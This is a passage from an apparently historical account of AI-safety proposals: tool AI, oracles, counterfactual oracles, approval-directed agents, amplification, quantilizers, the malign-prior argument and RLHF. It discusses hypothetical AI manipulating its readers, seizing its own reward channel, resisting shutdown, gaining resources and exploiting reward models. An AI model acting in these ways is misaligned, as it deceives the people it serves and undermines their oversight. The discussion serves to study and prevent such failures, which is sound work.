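Explaining the plan may be harder still. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check how the protein folds. The designers might tell the machine to prefer plans that users will understand or believe. This would give it a reason to choose its words for their effect on the reader, as the oracle in the bank example does. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts certain death, and the prediction comes true because the patient gives up hope and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

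Designers can avoid some of this trouble by scoring the plan instead of the message. Suppose a bakery owner asks how to increase her profits. Cutting wages would add £50,000 a year, but she would refuse if she understood the proposal. Opening an hour earlier would add £20,000, and she would agree. A program that scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out ranks the wage cut first, and the owner turns it down. A program that scores each message by what happens after she reads it gives 0 to an honest description of the wage cut, 20,000 to an honest description of the earlier opening, and 50,000 to a misleading description that gets her to cut wages. Karnofsky's two steps describe the first program. Yudkowsky's warning is sound, but it applies much more strongly to the second.

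Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software naturally gives advice rather than acting. A computer moves data in memory without a user approving each step, and a car adjusts its own fuel mixture. He argued that people notice the programs that display things to them and overlook the much larger number that just act. He listed well-known AI researchers and science-fiction writers who had thought about dangerous AI without settling on tools as the answer. The list is a fair reply to the charge of negligence, but it provides little evidence about whether tools would be safe.

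In the comments, Karnofsky asked about running AIXI as a tool. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would keep adjusting the program until its policies looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that the programs AIXI uses to make predictions might represent the world in any way, and that its plans are strings of output signals, so there might be nothing in it that a person could read as "this will burn down the house".

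He also doubted that a machine could list "the effects" of a plan without knowing what people care about. Every action has a vast number of effects, so someone has to decide which to mention. A plan to free up storage space might involve deleting everyone's music, and a machine that didn't know people value music might not mention that.

Karnofsky pointed out that he couldn't understand Google Maps' internal calculations either, but he could still use the display its programmers had built. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a guide. The winning entry in a competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like had blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of finding out. Neither man had looked into it in detail. Most software gets better the way Karnofsky proposed,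 through testing, inspection and correction, but this approach depends on people being able to recognise a bad plan.

### Bostrom's four types

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts advanced AIs into four types. Suppose a farmer has a diseased wheat crop. An *oracle* answers her question about which fungus is responsible. A *genie* sprays the field on her command, then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* runs the farm, deciding for itself what needs doing. A *tool* is a system not designed to pursue goals, such as a program that displays a map of the infected areas. Some later writers argued that language models fit none of these types.

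According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought oracles, genies and sovereigns differed little in what they could ultimately achieve, because each could more or less do the work of the others. Someone with an oracle could ask it what a sovereign would do, then do it herself. He also thought it was less obvious than it looks how the types rank for safety. An oracle gives great power to whoever asks the questions, and it might work perfectly for someone with terrible aims. A genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval. But owners who plan to keep a genie under strict physical confinement might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints.

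Bostrom was doubtful about tools because he expected a powerful one to work by searching. Its users would specify what counts as a solution, and the software would search an enormous range of possibilities for one that fits. It might find a solution that meets the specification but is disastrous, much as the evolved circuit passed its designers' test by working as a radio, which they hadn't imagined. A person could still review the solution and reject it, if they could see what was wrong with it.

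Bostrom also worried that the search for a solution could itself be dangerous. Good software for hard problems would have to manage its own work by deciding where to look first, what information to collect and how to use its computing time. If it were sophisticated enough, it might work out that more computers would help, or that someone might interrupt it before it finished. It would then have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off as an agent whose programmers gave it a goal. Bostrom suggested that it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to get one by accident.

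Bostrom's argument depends on what the software can search through, as well as how well it searches. A route planner can compare millions of routes without ever evaluating whether to get a faster processor, because it searches only routes. The danger arises if the search includes actions by the computer itself and the software has a good enough model of the world to predict their effects. A program that solves general problems might well need both features, but the argument doesn't show that every powerful tool would have them.

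### Why people might turn tools into agents

In his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", Gwern Branwen accepted that tools might be possible but argued that people would replace them with agents anyway, for an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that someone must read a tool's advice, decide whether to follow it and then do the work. This is far too slow for high-speed trading and expensive almost everywhere else. As the machine improves, its supervisors correct fewer mistakes, so a company that removes the supervisors saves money and loses little. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same.

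The technical reason is that choosing actions can make a system better at answering questions. Suppose researchers have 1,023 doses of a chemical, ordered by strength, and want to find the weakest one that kills a bacterium. A program that chooses its own tests can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs 10 tests. A program that receives results in random order will usually need several hundred, because it has to wait for the results of both the strongest dose that fails and the weakest that works. Gwern thought the same applied to many other choices, such as which examples to learn from, how long to think about a problem, when to look something up and how to design the next network.

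Gwern's economic argument is strong because it doesn't require anyone to want a dangerous machine. His technical argument shows less, because a program that picks the next dose to test chooses actions but has no reason to resist its owner switching it off. His examples make it likely that useful systems will act, but they don't show whether those systems will also have the kind of long-term goals that worried Bostrom. Developers of language models later tested his prediction.

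### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a "counterfactual oracle" to be safe even if it was an agent. It earns reward only for answers that no one sees.

Suppose people ask it 1,000 questions, and each time a random device gives the answer a 1% chance of staying hidden. On about 990 occasions the machine shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer. On about 10 occasions nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits to see what happens and gives the machine a reward for accuracy. For a question about a number, the reward could be:

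R = I × −(F − o)²

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. The oracle doesn't know beforehand which will happen. It can't gain anything by influencing its readers, because its reward is 0 whenever it has readers. Its best strategy is always to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies had profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the profit the network predicted.

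The company makes 6 if nobody sees the prediction. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for accuracy when people see its prediction, could predict 10.5. The profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the inflated prediction would come true. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by answering 10.5, because that answer carries a 1% chance of a reward of −(6 − 10.5)² = −20.25, or about −0.2 on average, while the answer 6 gets 0. It therefore predicts 6, and when people read that, the company makes 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero when its answers stayed hidden, but not when people saw them.

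The oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, so its answers are systematically wrong about the world its readers live in. Readers can want this. If the oracle predicts a flood that would happen without a warning, they can repair the dam. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a 2021 paper, makes this point about predictions of future risks, which people generally hope to prove false. The paper's version of the oracle hides answers only in the imaginary world that the machine uses for planning, never in the real one.

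In the original design, people must do without the answers that stay hidden. If they ask whether a medical treatment works and the answer is hidden, they must still test the treatment to get a result to compare the answer with. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict that they would and base its answer on a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If only 1% of answers are scored, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

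The design also assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer and optimises only for its reward on the current question. Even then, it has no reason to *avoid* influencing people. If two wordings are equally accurate but one would cause a panic, both earn the same reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", earns reward for answers that people read, but it can choose only from a short list that its owners consider safe. For example, they might ask it which of several companies' shares will do best next week. Its answer could itself make a share rise, so the design works best for questions whose answers don't depend on what people hear. Its owners also have to be careful about combining answers, because two oracles that each choose from 32 safe messages can produce 1,024 pairs, some of which may be unsafe.

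### How a text predictor compares

These designs differ from a text predictor in what earns a good score, whether the system's output can affect that score, and where the data come from.

| Design | What earns a good score | Can its output affect the score? | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that is an agent | Whatever its goal is, such as correct predictions | Yes, through its readers | Information its owners supply |
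| Genie or sovereign | Results in the world | Yes, by acting | Its own observations |
| Karnofsky's tool | A plan's predicted effect on P | Not if it scores plans instead of messages | A fixed data set |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | How its answer turns out | Yes, within a short list | Events after people read the answer |
| Counterfactual oracle | Accuracy when nobody reads the answer | Not if the scorer is secure | Events after a hidden answer |
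| Text predictor in training | The probability it gave to the next token | No | Text that already exists |

A base model in training is closest to the counterfactual oracle, because its predictions can't change the text they are scored against. It also has plenty of scored predictions to learn from. AI-risk writers had worked out why it is safer to score predictions that can't influence what they predict, and ordinary language-model training works that way.

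But the counterfactual oracle predicts a company's profit, while a text predictor predicts what someone would *write* about the profit, including any undue optimism. Once developers reward the text predictor for answers that people rate highly, its score also starts to depend on its readers, and it can score higher by pleasing or misleading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracle to remove that incentive.

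## Imitation, approval and prediction as safer targets

A counterfactual oracle predicts things like profits and floods. A few researchers thought a machine would be safer if it mainly predicted people, then did what they would do or approve of. Paul Christiano worked on this idea more than anyone else, and according to AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI risk, he later led OpenAI's language model alignment team. His early essays are a sensible place to look for signs that anyone in this literature foresaw such models.

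### Acting on approval

In December 2014 Christiano pointed out that most thinking about AI safety was about machines with goals, and asked only how to make those goals agreeable to people. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes an alternative. An overseer called Hugh has a machine called Arthur, which chooses each action in three steps:

1. It lists the actions it could take now.
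2. For each one, it predicts the rating Hugh would give if he thought about that action at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

Hugh doesn't actually rate anything in most cases, so he can oversee many such machines while lying on a beach.

Approval-direction differs from maximising total approval over time. Suppose Arthur handles Hugh's post for ten days, and Hugh would rate an honest day's work at 0.8. Arthur could instead take over the rating system on the first day, which Hugh would rate at 0, and then give itself 1 on each of the other nine days. A machine that maximises total approval would take over the system, because that earns 9 in total instead of 8. An approval-directed machine would sort the post, because it compares only the ratings of today's actions, 0.8 and 0.

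The drawback is that Arthur does something only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, it plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano thought there were several ways around this. The imagined Hugh could have assistants, fast computers, hindsight and far more time than the real one. Hugh could also rate small steps in Arthur's reasoning, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. Arthur could then help Hugh become a better overseer for a more powerful successor.

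Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage in an approval-directed agent than in one pursuing a goal. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, does sloppy work and someone soon notices. But a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its owner.

Hugh needs to choose his ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0.999 for being too cautious and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, staying off has an expected rating of 0.999 and crossing has 0.99, so Arthur stays off.

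The essay considers what Arthur might be built from. In the easy case, programmers have a system that can answer questions in ordinary language and give a probability to any sentence, so they can ask it how Hugh would rate each action after a few hours' thought. A language model comes fairly close to this, but it predicts what people write, and what people write may be false. In the hardest case, Arthur can learn only from examples of past ratings, and Christiano was less comfortable with that.

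Readers of the essay saw that a machine that learns from examples might learn to treat "approval" as whatever number someone enters in the log. It would then rate seizing the keyboard and typing 1 as an excellent action, even if it looked only one step ahead. One suggested defence was to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. If each action is a single keystroke, Hugh can object to the first suspicious one.

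A participant in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion thought the scheme's only advantage was that it made the machine lazy. The machine might want to turn the Earth into paperclips but would never get round to it, because it cared only about how much its next action would please its creator. He added that this wasn't an entirely bad idea, since it might give people an oracle that chose the answers they were most likely to like. Developers later trained chatbots in much the same way.

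Christiano's own main doubt was about Arthur's internal decisions. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur may need to decide what to calculate and what to look up, and it might do so by pursuing goals. Christiano hoped that Hugh's approval could guide these decisions too, but thought this would depend on how AI developed.

He also wrote in 2014 that some ways of building AI probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent. His example was a search that tries many possible programs and keeps those that behave intelligently, without anyone understanding how they work. Fortunately, he thought, AGI was unlikely to come from such a search. By about 2016 he had changed his mind and believed he could aim for approval in neural networks trained from start to finish on examples, which is how language models are trained.

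MIRI adopted part of this approach in its second agenda. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine asking a machine to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. People might approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, and disapprove of a plan to fill the world with robotic laboratories that would work quickly but badly damage the biosphere. The difficulty is finding a training objective that reliably leads to the more modest plan.

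### Copying a person

Designers can also leave out the ratings and train a machine to do what Hugh would do. The machine doesn't need a list of human values, because it picks up Hugh's habits and scruples along with his skills. It won't try to take over a power station unless Hugh might. This is a big improvement for someone worried about a maximiser that finds a disastrous plan no human would think of.

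But a perfect copy of Hugh is no better than Hugh. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains that a program that mimics an expert well can match the expert, and proposes learning a reward from human feedback to do better than the expert. Copying also requires people to perform the task themselves rather than just judge the result, which they can't do for a task like moving a robot with six legs.

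The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a copy of a competent engineer could run much faster than the original, and a company could run ten thousand of them. *when to use quantilization*, a later LessWrong post, calls the result speed superintelligence and distinguishes it from a machine that thinks better than any person. Many fast engineers might be enough to change the world, but they could still lose to a rival machine that thought better.

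Christiano also worried about imperfect copies, because imitating someone can be harder than doing the job. An experienced cook turns a pancake by tossing the pan. A clumsy robot that copies the toss drops the pancake, while a robot whose only goal is a cooked pancake uses a spatula. The training score also may not reveal rare mistakes. A copy that acts like the cook 9,999 times out of 10,000 scores extremely well, whatever it does the other time.

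### Amplification

Christiano proposed to get past the limit on ability by imitating a person who has help, and then repeating the process, a scheme he called *iterated amplification*. It starts with a model trained to answer questions as Hugh would. Hugh then tackles harder questions by splitting them into parts and giving the parts to copies of that model. This is slow and uses a lot of computation, so the designers train a second model to give the same answers directly. Hugh uses copies of the second model to answer still harder questions, and so on.

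Suppose Hugh spends ten minutes on each question and may consult five copies of the latest model. The first model gives answers worth 10 minutes of his work. With five copies of it, Hugh can give answers worth 10 + 5 × 10 = 60 minutes, and the second model learns to produce these. The third model's answers are worth 310 minutes and the sixth's are worth 39,060 minutes, or 651 hours, although Hugh never spends more than ten minutes on a question. At every stage, the overseer is Hugh plus five copies of the existing model, so it should be slightly more capable than the model in training.

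This calculation assumes that people can divide any task into ten-minute pieces. That seems reasonable for checking a long contract, but much less so for learning a new branch of mathematics, where someone may need months of practice before they can ask good questions. The sixth model's answer also represents 3,906 pieces of work. If one piece in a thousand goes wrong, the answer contains about four mistakes, and Hugh needs some way to notice them.

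Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in 2018. He thought Christiano kept assuming that training a system for some behaviour would produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky expected the result to mostly fit but have many odd "squiggles", and thought a large structure built from such parts might not be safe at all. Christiano expected each stage to help oversee the next, and thought this would catch many such faults if the overseer could understand how the new model reached its answers. Neither had much experimental evidence for his view.

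### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise between imitating people and maximising expected utility. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, describes a *quantilizer*. Designers start with the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. They rank these actions by expected utility and keep the best fraction, q. The machine then picks one of them at random, in proportion to the same weights. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to picking the best action a person might conceivably take.

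Suppose a fund wants a program to make money on the stock market and gives it a utility function that counts only profit. Out of a million plans that human traders might write, one would make a huge profit by crashing the market. A maximiser chooses that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the 10,000 most profitable plans, including the disastrous one, and picks among them at random, so the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000. If the disastrous plan were not among the 10,000 most profitable, the quantilizer would never choose it.

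The general bound takes only two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cut-off get a probability of zero. The rest had a total probability of q between them and must now add up to 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. For every action, then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative and which the designers may know nothing about. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives:

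Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × C(a)

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from the person acting instead. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the person, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. If people cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most one time in 10,000.

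Taylor also proved that designers who know nothing about where the hidden costs lie can't get a better guarantee without giving up some expected utility. If a machine takes some action more than 1/q times as often as a person would, all the hidden cost might lie in that action. The quantilizer gets the highest expected utility of any rule that respects this limit. According to a comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, this theorem is the important part of the work, because keeping a system close to some safe behaviour is a common idea. Chatbot developers, for instance, penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

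The guarantee weakens as people ask for more. If only one in a billion plans that a person might write contains a cure for cancer, the designers need a q of about a billionth to have a good chance of getting it. The bound then multiplies a one-in-a-million risk by a billion, which rules out nothing. One critic argued that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits of choices, about 6.6 bits when q is 0.01, which would make it safe to the extent that it is weak.

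MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when they have to act repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and people take all three one time in a million. A machine that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01 can make each one 100 times as likely. Over three steps, that makes the disaster a million times as likely, so it could become certain.

The bound also covers only harm. *When to use quantilization* points out that ordinary actions may also have hidden benefits, and that a quantilizer can select against these. An auditor who works slowly sometimes uncovers a fraud that nobody asked about, but a machine that picks from the fastest 1% of audits might never find one. If hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Obtaining the range of human actions in the first place also requires a very good predictor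 of people.

### Could someone steer a predictor from inside?

In 2016 Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor might be dangerous. He considered Solomonoff's predictor, which gives weight to every computer program that fits the data and more weight to shorter ones. Suppose people point a camera at the world, use the predictor to forecast what the camera will record next, and base important decisions on the forecasts.

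Some short programs simulate universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) mentions Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules that can produce complicated patterns. Intelligent beings might develop in one of these universes. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was using such a predictor, they could make their universe output exactly what the camera records. The program simulating their universe would then keep its weight as the data came in. When an important decision came up, they could change the output to suit themselves.

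This matters only if their program has a lot of weight compared with an honest one. An honest program has to describe the laws of physics and also specify where in the universe the camera is, which may take many bits. The beings could aim at whatever data someone is using to make important decisions, and Christiano thought this might take fewer bits. Saving even 10 bits would give their program 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the honest one.

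The limit on the predictor's total error doesn't rule this out. A badly wrong prediction adds at most 1 to a total that can run into the hundreds, and someone who can choose when to be wrong doesn't need many such predictions.

The argument is strange, and people still dispute it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer program can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities, so beings inside a program couldn't calculate them either, or simulate anyone who does. They might still manage a rough estimate, but it isn't obvious that this would be enough. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, describes a different doubt he used to hold. If an ideal reasoner takes seriously the possibility that someone is simulating its world and will interfere, perhaps we should too, and then the prediction isn't a mistake. He later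 changed his mind somewhat. amdemski, in *malign prior arguments*, lists replies from 2018 to 2025, including one whose title accepts the argument but says it's not a big deal.

No developer trains a model by weighing every possible program, so the argument doesn't transfer directly to a text predictor. The danger would arise in practice only if training produced a network that had its own aims and predicted well until it had a chance to act on them. Even so, in 2016 at least one safety researcher was worrying about a system that did nothing but predict.

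### Planning for methods people already had

In November 2016 Christiano argued that safety researchers should prepare for what he called "prosaic" AGI, meaning a system built from known methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, with far more computing power and no new insight into how intelligence works. He thought the chance of AGI being built this way was more than 10%. He also thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of data could do surprisingly well compared with programs whose designers tried to work out how to think.

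If that happened, people might have AGI without understanding it any better than they did in 2016, so waiting would not teach them how to make it safe. They also wouldn't lose much by starting before they knew the details. If the likeliest design has a 25% chance of being the right one, waiting until the right design is known makes an hour's work at most four times as useful. Christiano guessed that an hour of safety work would be about ten times as valuable if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and an early AGI was more likely to be a prosaic one.

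Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that making prosaic AGI safe was probably infeasible and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to prove that nobody can solve a problem. If prosaic AGI could not be made safe, he wanted strong evidence of that, because governments and laboratories would then have to coordinate to avoid building it.

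In the same essay, he wrote that a superhuman version would most likely learn by reinforcement learning, because he thought extending other methods beyond human performance would require new ideas. He expected this even though he was the researcher most interested in predicting people. He found it easy to imagine such a system playing games with superhuman skill. His example of the danger was an automated company that maximises its profit and outcompetes human organisations, partly by manipulating people and influencing governments.

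### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained one network to predict which behaviour a person would prefer, and a second to earn reward from the first. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. They wanted to address a problem that Bostrom and others had described, which is that nobody knows how to write a reward function for a task such as scrambling an egg.

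Three processes ran at the same time. A program acted in a game or a simulated robot body, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase its predicted reward. Software chose pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person said which was better, or that they were equally good or impossible to compare. A reward model then learned to agree with the person's choices. If the model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability:

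P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A clip whose total is 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to about 84%.

On eight simulated robot tasks, the method needed only 700 human comparisons to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons that software generated from the true reward, it did slightly better than training on that reward directly. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. The program failed to get past the first level of *Qbert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro* it beat the comparable reinforcement learner, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

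The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Overall, people judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its surroundings, and Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the conference abstract. A typical Atari run needed about $36 of labour at the American minimum wage and $25 of computing.

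One test showed how a fixed reward model can go wrong. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model, trained only on comparisons of early play, was a poor guide to the positions the program reached later. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

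Other researchers had trained systems on human judgements for years, and Christiano and colleagues cite many of them. Their contribution was to reduce the human feedback required enough to make the method practical for large neural networks. Developers later used it to train chatbots and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method differs from approval-direction. Arthur picks each action by how Hugh would rate that action, whereas the program in the experiment maximises its total predicted reward over time. It can therefore accept a low reward now for a higher one later, which approval-direction was designed to prevent.

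### What Christiano expected of language models

Several years later, Christiano said that by 2017 he had expected RLHF to work fairly well on language models. He said this expectation affected his choice of research and his discussions inside OpenAI, but admitted that it wasn't clear from his public writing. The 2017 paper is indeed entirely about games and robots, so the main evidence that he expected this is his own memory.

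He also said he had long expected AI to predict what people would approve of well before it became catastrophically dangerous, and the old essays support this. In 2014 he doubted that an approval-directed agent would have serious trouble working out what Hugh wanted. He wrote that even a weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him sweets and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. He mainly feared systems whose proposals people couldn't understand, and systems that behaved well only until they could get away with behaving badly.

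Christiano named two things he got wrong. He had overestimated how much a language model would need to split tasks into small pieces, when it could often write out its reasoning in one long passage. This makes amplification look less necessary than he had thought. He also mainly expected, in 2018 and 2019, something like AlphaZero, with reinforcement learning using most of the computing power. After developers began using much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason, a reader suggested that he was less wrong about this than he believed.

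In autumn 2018 he privately wrote down some probabilities for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave a 7.5% chance that people would have it by 2028 through training on tasks of under 5,000 words, using human feedback or other easily obtained measures of success. He gave another 7.5% chance that such training would produce smart enough models by then, but that engineers would need five to ten more years to put them to full use. He thought these probabilities were higher than almost anyone else in machine learning would have given.

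His safety work also didn't lead OpenAI to build language models. Alec Radford, a researcher there, trained a transformer to predict text in 2018 because it was a natural thing to try with the new design, not as part of anyone's plan for safer AI.

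## Games and simulated worlds at the laboratories, 2015–2017

When Christiano wrote in 2016 that a superhuman AI would most likely learn by reinforcement learning, most of the exciting news in AI supported that view. Game-playing systems seemed to learn on their own what to do, and one design could learn many games. Neural networks had also become good at recognising images, transcribing speech and translating, but each of those systems did one job, which it usually learned from examples that people had prepared.

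### From Atari to AlphaZero

In February 2015, DeepMind published a stronger version of its Atari player, called DQN, in *Nature*. The 2013 version had played seven games, and DQN played 49. It used the same network design and settings for every game (Kumaran and Hassabis, *From Pixels to Actions*, 2015), and beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of them.

The researchers scored DQN on a scale where random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%. If random play scores 200 points and the tester scores 1,200, a program that scores 950 is at 75%. DQN passed 75% in more than half the games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks.

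DQN's design was general, but it had to learn each game from scratch, so each trained player could play only one. Kumaran and Hassabis still hoped this kind of technology would help build more useful products, and imagined someone asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. They didn't explain how a system that learned to play games would learn to understand the request.

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned only by playing itself. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed most of what was specific to Go.

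AlphaZero's network looks at a position and gives a probability p to each move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search uses these to explore promising continuations, and produces an improved set of move probabilities, π. After each game against itself, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for the positions that came up:

(z − v)² − Σ π × log p

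Here z is the result of the game, and the sum covers the possible moves. The full formula also penalises large weights. If the network valued a player's position at 0.2 and that player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. It has the same form as a language model's penalty, except that AlphaZero learns to predict the results of its own search instead of a human's writing. Christiano's amplification works similarly, with copies of the model helping Hugh as the search helps the network.

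| Game | Training time needed to overtake a leading program | Result of a 100-game match after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours, against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 60 wins and 40 losses against an AlphaGo Zero with 3 days' training |

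AlphaZero's training times were short partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games for it to learn from. But it examined only 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it must have been far better at choosing which ones to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

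The word "general" here covers three board games, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each. AlphaZero was also given the rules of each game, so its search could compute exactly what position any move would lead to. A machine working in a hospital could not search this way, because nobody can give it complete rules for what happens there.

### Worlds for a general agent

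If one algorithm could learn 49 games, an obvious next step was to train a single agent on many more and see whether it became generally capable. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, had already suggested games as a test of general intelligence. By the end of 2016 several laboratories were building places to train and test such agents:

- OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, in April, and Universe, a collection of a thousand games and browser tasks, in December.
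- DeepMind announced DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes, fruit-gathering tasks and laser-tag games built on the 1999 shooting game *Quake III Arena*.
- Microsoft turned *Minecraft* into an AI platform called Project Malmo.
- DeepMind and the games company Blizzard began turning the strategy game *StarCraft II* into another, while Facebook released software for training agents on the original *StarCraft*.

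OpenAI's announcement of *Universe* (2016) described AlphaGo as still "Narrow AI", because nobody could explain a different board game to it and expect it to play. OpenAI's staff thought one obstacle was that researchers started each agent from nothing, so it brought no experience to a new task. Universe was meant to give agents the "wide repertoire of tasks" they needed to develop knowledge of the world and reusable problem-solving methods. A single agent that could use this experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly would be, in their view, "a major step towards general intelligence".

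DeepMind's argument was similar. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, including Legg, begin *DeepMind Lab* (2016) with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They add that a potentially large part of human and animal intelligence comes directly from the richness of the physical world, and is unlikely to arise without it. Robots could learn in the real world, but they are slow and expensive, so a detailed virtual world seemed a good compromise.

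The mazes in DeepMind Lab show why variety might help. An agent that gets a new maze every time has to learn how to explore, because it can't just memorise the turns. Across thousands of different tasks, an agent might do better by learning what they have in common, such as how objects move, than by learning a separate trick for each. This works only if the tasks have enough in common with one another and with the work people eventually want done.

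The agent also has to earn some reward before it can learn from rewards. Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct clicks in a row, and the agent has 20 places to click each time. Clicking at random succeeds about once in ten trillion (20¹⁰) attempts. OpenAI ran into this problem straight away on some browser tasks, where reinforcement learning had trouble finding rewards. The researchers solved those tasks by training the agent to copy human demonstrations. By contrast, OpenAI's starter agent learned *Pong* in an hour. It won by 17 points in a game to 21, at a speed at which humans lost by 11. When DeepMind released its *StarCraft II* environment in August 2017, its first agents made no significant progress on the full game.

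Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, had been more confident in December 2016, when he wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016). He thought data had been crucial when researchers mainly trained classifiers, but that agents needed rich worlds to act in. He was right about computation, but most of the progress in general-purpose AI over the next few years came from a very large static dataset, the text of the Internet. Environments became central again only once developers had language models to put in them.

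DeepMind Lab soon became dated. *Unity* (2018), which describes a competing platform, notes that DeepMind Lab's engine used decades-old technology, so its physics was far from realistic. By 2023 *The Animal-AI Environment* listed it as no longer actively maintained. DeepMind Lab was meant to produce intelligence through reward, but by then it had also become a source of static training data. For *A Generalist Agent* (2022), researchers recorded an agent playing 254 of its levels and used the recordings to help train Gato, a single network that learned to predict recorded actions as well as text.

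### The cleaning robot

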